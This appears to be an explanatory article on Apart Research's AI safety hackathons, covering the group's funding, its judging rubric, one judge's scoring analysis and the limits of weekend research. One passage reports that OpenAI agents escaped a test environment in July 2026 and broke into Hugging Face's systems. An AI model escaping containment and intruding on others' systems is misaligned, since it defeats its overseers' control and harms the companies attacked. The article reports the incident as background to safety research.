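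This is Apart's own account, given while it still hoped for money from the same funders. Kran also blamed Apart for not noticing the fund's shortage, for expanding on the assumption that donations would keep growing as they had from 2022 to 2024, and for telling too few people about its work. Some people thought it only ran hackathons or mainly served undergraduates, but Kran said that most of its working hours went into longer research programmes and that perhaps 30% to 40% of hackathon participants were mid-career technical professionals.

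Kran also thought that Apart should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where its staff could have answered funders' doubts in person before the funders decided. Apart had built its programmes so that researchers would not need to move to those cities, but being elsewhere made it harder for Apart to raise money. Kran added that grants for specific research projects were fairly easy to find, but only a few funders would pay to bring new people into the field, which is the main purpose of the hackathons.

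During the campaign, Apart told a donor that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, with the main task of finding a successor, and that it planned to hold hackathons more often. Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, a former research engineer there, has since taken over as chief executive. Apart survived, and by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half as many as it had budgeted for, and was running its largest hackathon up to then.

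## How good is research done in a weekend?

Few hackathon reports become papers, so the judges' scores are the only assessment most of them get. Apart recruits the judges and wrote the scale they use. There seems to be no published independent review of the submissions, and the most detailed criticism comes from a judge, local organisers and Apart itself.

### How the judges score a report

Judges score each report from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria: "Impact Potential & Innovation" (how much the work would matter if it succeeded), "Execution Quality" (how soundly the team did it), and "Presentation & Clarity" (how well the team explained it). Schipper, a judge at the September 2026 event, quotes the rubric's description of a 3 as "solid hackathon work", or what one would expect from a competent team in a weekend. To get a 3 for execution, a team must also acknowledge the limitations of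 its work. A 5 is exceptional, and Apart expects "no more than ~5-10% of projects" to earn one on any of the three.

The scale therefore compares reports with other weekend work, so a 3 for execution doesn't mean a study would pass peer review. Scores from different years are hard to compare because the criteria have changed. Around the time of its 2024 agent security hackathon, Apart usually scored progress on the topic, impact on AI safety, and quality or reproducibility, with no separate score for presentation. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues list novelty, impact, rigour and clarity as the criteria for the April 2026 biosecurity event.

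Teams receive the judges' written comments without the judges' names. Apart aims to send feedback to every team, but can do so only if the assigned judges file their reviews. Schipper considers the public rubric and the weight given to written feedback better than what most review processes offer, and particularly likes the stated frequency of 5s because others can hold judges to it.

### One judge's eight reports

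Schipper read seven of the eight assigned reports in one long evening and the last the next day. Schipper expected to become stricter or more lenient while reading, so first copied out the rubric word for word and wrote questions, each affecting only one score. The questions for execution included whether an outsider could check the central claim, whether the team said what its work did not show, and whether it had read the primary sources or only coverage of them. Schipper also wrote a sentence justifying each project's scores, to compare with later reports at the same level.

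A short script then summarised the scores before Schipper revised anything:

| | Impact | Execution | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports scoring 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports scoring 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reports scoring 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Reports scoring 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reports scoring 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.88 |
| Mean of the first four read | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Mean of the last four read | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

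Execution was the weakest area, and five of the eight reports scored below 3 on it. Schipper judged that two of the eight "stood up properly", a normal result for a weekend event. The lack of 5s is unsurprising in a batch this small.

Schipper took the rise of 0.75 in presentation scores as a sign of growing leniency, but the rise alone is weak evidence for that. If the same eight scores had come in random order, the two halves would have differed by at least 0.75 in either direction about half the time. Schipper's rereading of the first four reports is more informative. Schipper stood by two of the verdicts and decided that the other two had been too harsh. Although Schipper already knew the script's result, this still suggests that a report's score can depend on when the judge reads it.

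The eight reports are weak evidence about the other 226. Even if Apart assigned them at random, two sound reports out of eight would be consistent with anywhere from about 3% to 65% of all entries being sound. Another judge might also have chosen a different two. Still, a careful judge who followed the rubric closely found most of the eight below Apart's own standard for solid weekend work, at least in execution.

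### What a weekend leaves out

Two days is too short for much of what makes an experimental result believable, such as proper controls, repeated runs and replication by another team. Kran has said that participants often have no working code, or no idea at all, on Sunday morning and still win the top prize. He meant this as encouragement, but it also means that the experiment behind a winning report may have taken less than a day.

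Weekend projects can be defended as first versions. A small result with clearly stated limits can be a good reason to run a larger study, and the rubric rewards teams for stating the limits. This defence holds as long as readers treat the report as preliminary. Extra time might not help every project. Prince and Josh, two interns at the start-up programme Entrepreneurs First, ran a 12-hour AI security hackathon for about 30 people and noticed diminishing returns in events much longer than that. But their teams were building prototypes for possible companies, and a prototype that works is more or less finished, without the further checking that a promising experiment needs.

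Newcomers may also choose questions that aren't worth answering. In its funding application for the first half of 2024, Apart Research named a lack of "research taste" as a risk, both for participants and for Apart itself. Research taste is the sense of which problems are important and likely to be tractable, and people usually develop it slowly. Apart feared that aspiring researchers would spend too much time on fruitless work. Its remedies were regular discussions with mentors, outside advice and peer review, most of which suit a fellowship better than a weekend.

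Organisers can help a weekend team choose its research question. For the December 2026 event, Apart Research tells participants that judges will prefer early warning signs to explanations after the fact, and methods that will still work on next year's AI agents. The Mexican hosts believe that their introductory talks clearly improved teams' proposals, though the final rankings were modest. Such help can steer beginners away from hopeless questions, but it can't replace knowing the literature well enough to see that someone has already answered a question.

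A related problem is that teams build a demonstration when they should be testing a claim. Many teams in Mexico initially planned to build one. Montalvo and colleagues call this an "industry MVP mindset", and Apart's vocabulary may encourage it. Its staff call the reports "research MVPs", and the stated goal of the December event is "a diversity of prototypes".

A prototype can be good research if the team measures how well it works. For example, a team that builds a tool to tell autonomous AI agents from human-steered ones needs to test it on agents whose controller is known and report how often it is wrong. One of the December tracks is for simulating such agents. In Mexico, mentors pressed teams on their research questions throughout the weekend. Daniel Hernández, a mentor in Guadalajara, recalled that by the final presentations teams could say where their solutions failed and what they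 had assumed. That is one mentor's impression, but checking for failures and assumptions is the right habit, and a remote team without a mentor would have to do it unprompted.

### Polish, reviewing time and novelty

Some reward for presentation is reasonable, since nobody can check or build on a report they can't follow. The bigger risk is that an attractive report also gets a higher score for execution. Schipper expected this even from judges who agree that the scores should be independent, and kept the questions separate to prevent it. The audience vote at the Los Angeles site in November 2026 didn't separate them, and people who have just heard a short talk can judge the speaker much more easily than the method.

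Prince and Josh tried to avoid the problem by judging only whether a project's core function worked. They told teams to show their live code and skip slides and attractive interfaces, though they later thought they should have said this more explicitly. The equivalent for a research report would be to check the data and rerun the analysis, but a judge can't do that in 20 to 30 minutes, and Apart doesn't require teams to submit code.

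Even with reviews this short, reading all 234 September entries once would take 78 to 117 hours, or the work of about 30 judges with eight reports each. A second review of every report would double that. To handle the load, Apart has recruited many judges, some of them from sponsors. It planned to have more than 40 judges for 100 or more teams at the April 2026 event, which would allow several reviews per report.

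That event also needed a separate check for information hazards, meaning details that could help someone cause harm. According to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, the organisers reviewed submissions before publishing them and restricted the release of risky code and data. They also rejected proposed tracks that would have had teams directly stress-test biosafety measures. For a subject like this, limiting what people may work on is probably safer than relying on reviewers to catch every dangerous report.

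In its mid-2025 appeal, Apart Research listed "diminishing returns on novelty" as a risk of the hackathon model. It planned to respond by keeping in close contact with AI companies and safety organisations and changing topics quickly. It has since shown that it can change topics quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apart built its September hackathon around the incident and used it again in November as the starting point for an event on groups of agents.

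A new topic doesn't guarantee new ideas, though. When 234 teams spend the same weekend on the same incident, many will probably think of the same things first. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues see some value in many independent attempts, which can indicate which problems are tractable and where the field has blind spots. This is a good argument for large events, but only if someone compares the reports afterwards. The group proposed to present such a comparison at a biosecurity workshop.

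### Does selecting people for longer work answer the criticism?

Apart's main reply is that a weekend is a way to find people and ideas for longer projects, a funnel described in its November 2025 appeal, JaimeRV's *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*. On this view, an event that produces 60 weak reports and two promising teams could be a success.

That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the hackathons waste money because most of the reports lead nowhere. It does not answer the complaint that the reports are poor, and it assumes that many will be. It also makes accurate judging more important, because an unfair score could deprive a strong team of its chance at a Fellowship, even though it does little harm to a project its team was going to abandon anyway.

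Apart has had other ways to catch such mistakes. In its early-2024 application, it listed poor selection of fellows as a risk and said it would judge candidates on the skills they showed during the hackathon and in a trial phase afterwards. The Studio later gave Apart several more weeks to see how a team worked. If Apart has dropped the Studio without replacing it, it now relies more on the weekend report. It could work out how much to rely on the report by comparing fellows' hackathon scores with how their projects turned out, although this would not cover the good teams it had rejected.

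Apart also presents the reports as an achievement in themselves. In early 2024 it called its hackathons "research incubators" and cited the number of projects as evidence, and it still gives the total on its *About* page. If the reports are mainly an entrance test, that number is a much better measure of how many teams took the test than of how much useful research they did.

### Reports written with AI

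AI tools have made it much easier to produce a report that looks complete by Sunday night, and may explain part of the recent growth in submissions. The submission form for the December 2026 event doesn't ask how a team used AI, though Apart may cover this in its guidelines or prize terms. A ban would be hard to enforce and somewhat out of place at an event about AI agents. Asking teams which parts they had checked themselves would be more useful to judges.

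A small experiment at Microsoft suggests what can go wrong. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four applied AI researchers 100 minutes and several AI tools to produce an empirical paper, with a silent observer for each team. All three reported that the AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it. Two admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting", and one stopped using AI to design its experiment after about half an hour. An automated system given the same problem wrote a complete draft in the time that remained, with no human checking it.

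The observers logged 33 exchanges with the AI tools. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five. The observers recorded no decision on the other 27, in some cases perhaps only because they couldn't keep up. The pilot had no control group without AI, and nobody independently scored the papers, so it cannot show that AI made the research worse. Hackathon teams also have far more time than the pilot's 100 minutes. If one of Apart's events produces more work than people can check, the problem may arise less within the teams than during judging, when a judge has half an hour for work that an AI system may have expanded well beyond what the team understands.

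AI review is not yet an easy alternative to human judging. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI systems that do research and write it up, concludes that the AI reviewer it tested "cannot be trusted in isolation". Peer review that also considered the material behind the papers found three kinds of failure. This is another reason for Apart to ask for code and data and to give judges time to examine them.

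Organisers of ordinary software competitions have similar worries. In *How I'm Running a Software Jam in a World of Slop*, Ellison-Taylor (2026) describes it as a familiar story that judges fall for a thin layer of software on top of ChatGPT. Judging research is arguably harder, because judges can try out software, but an invented result may look just like a real one on the page.

### Evidence from outside Apart

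Funders have looked at Apart's work but have said little publicly about the reports. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. In January 2025 it recommended another $161,280 for monthly events, according to the grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. The later grant suggests that Open Philanthropy was reasonably satisfied with some aspect of the work, but both notices give only the purpose of the money. A reviewer of an early application by Apart wondered whether it was "exaggerating stuff", and Apart replied that it had been careful not to overstate its case. They were discussing Apart's claims about itself, not the quality of particular projects.

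Research on hackathons in general supports some of the worries. In *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (2024), Falk, Nolte and eight other researchers and organisers from several fields warn that hackathons can repeat superficial approaches to complex social problems, including the assumption that technology will solve them. They think this happens partly because organisers rarely learn from events outside their own field. They also consider it acceptable, and occasionally desirable, for a team to finish with nothing to show. Apart could apply this by making clear that a failed experiment, honestly reported, can still score well.

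There is less evidence on what happens to projects later. Falk and colleagues cite an earlier review of 111 publications from ten disciplines, which called for studies that follow hackathons over time. The review also recommended studying whether projects continue after hackathons at universities, nonprofits and community groups, not just companies. Findings from company hackathons may not transfer well to Apart, since an employer can pay staff to finish a project, while most of Apart's participants have to find the time themselves.
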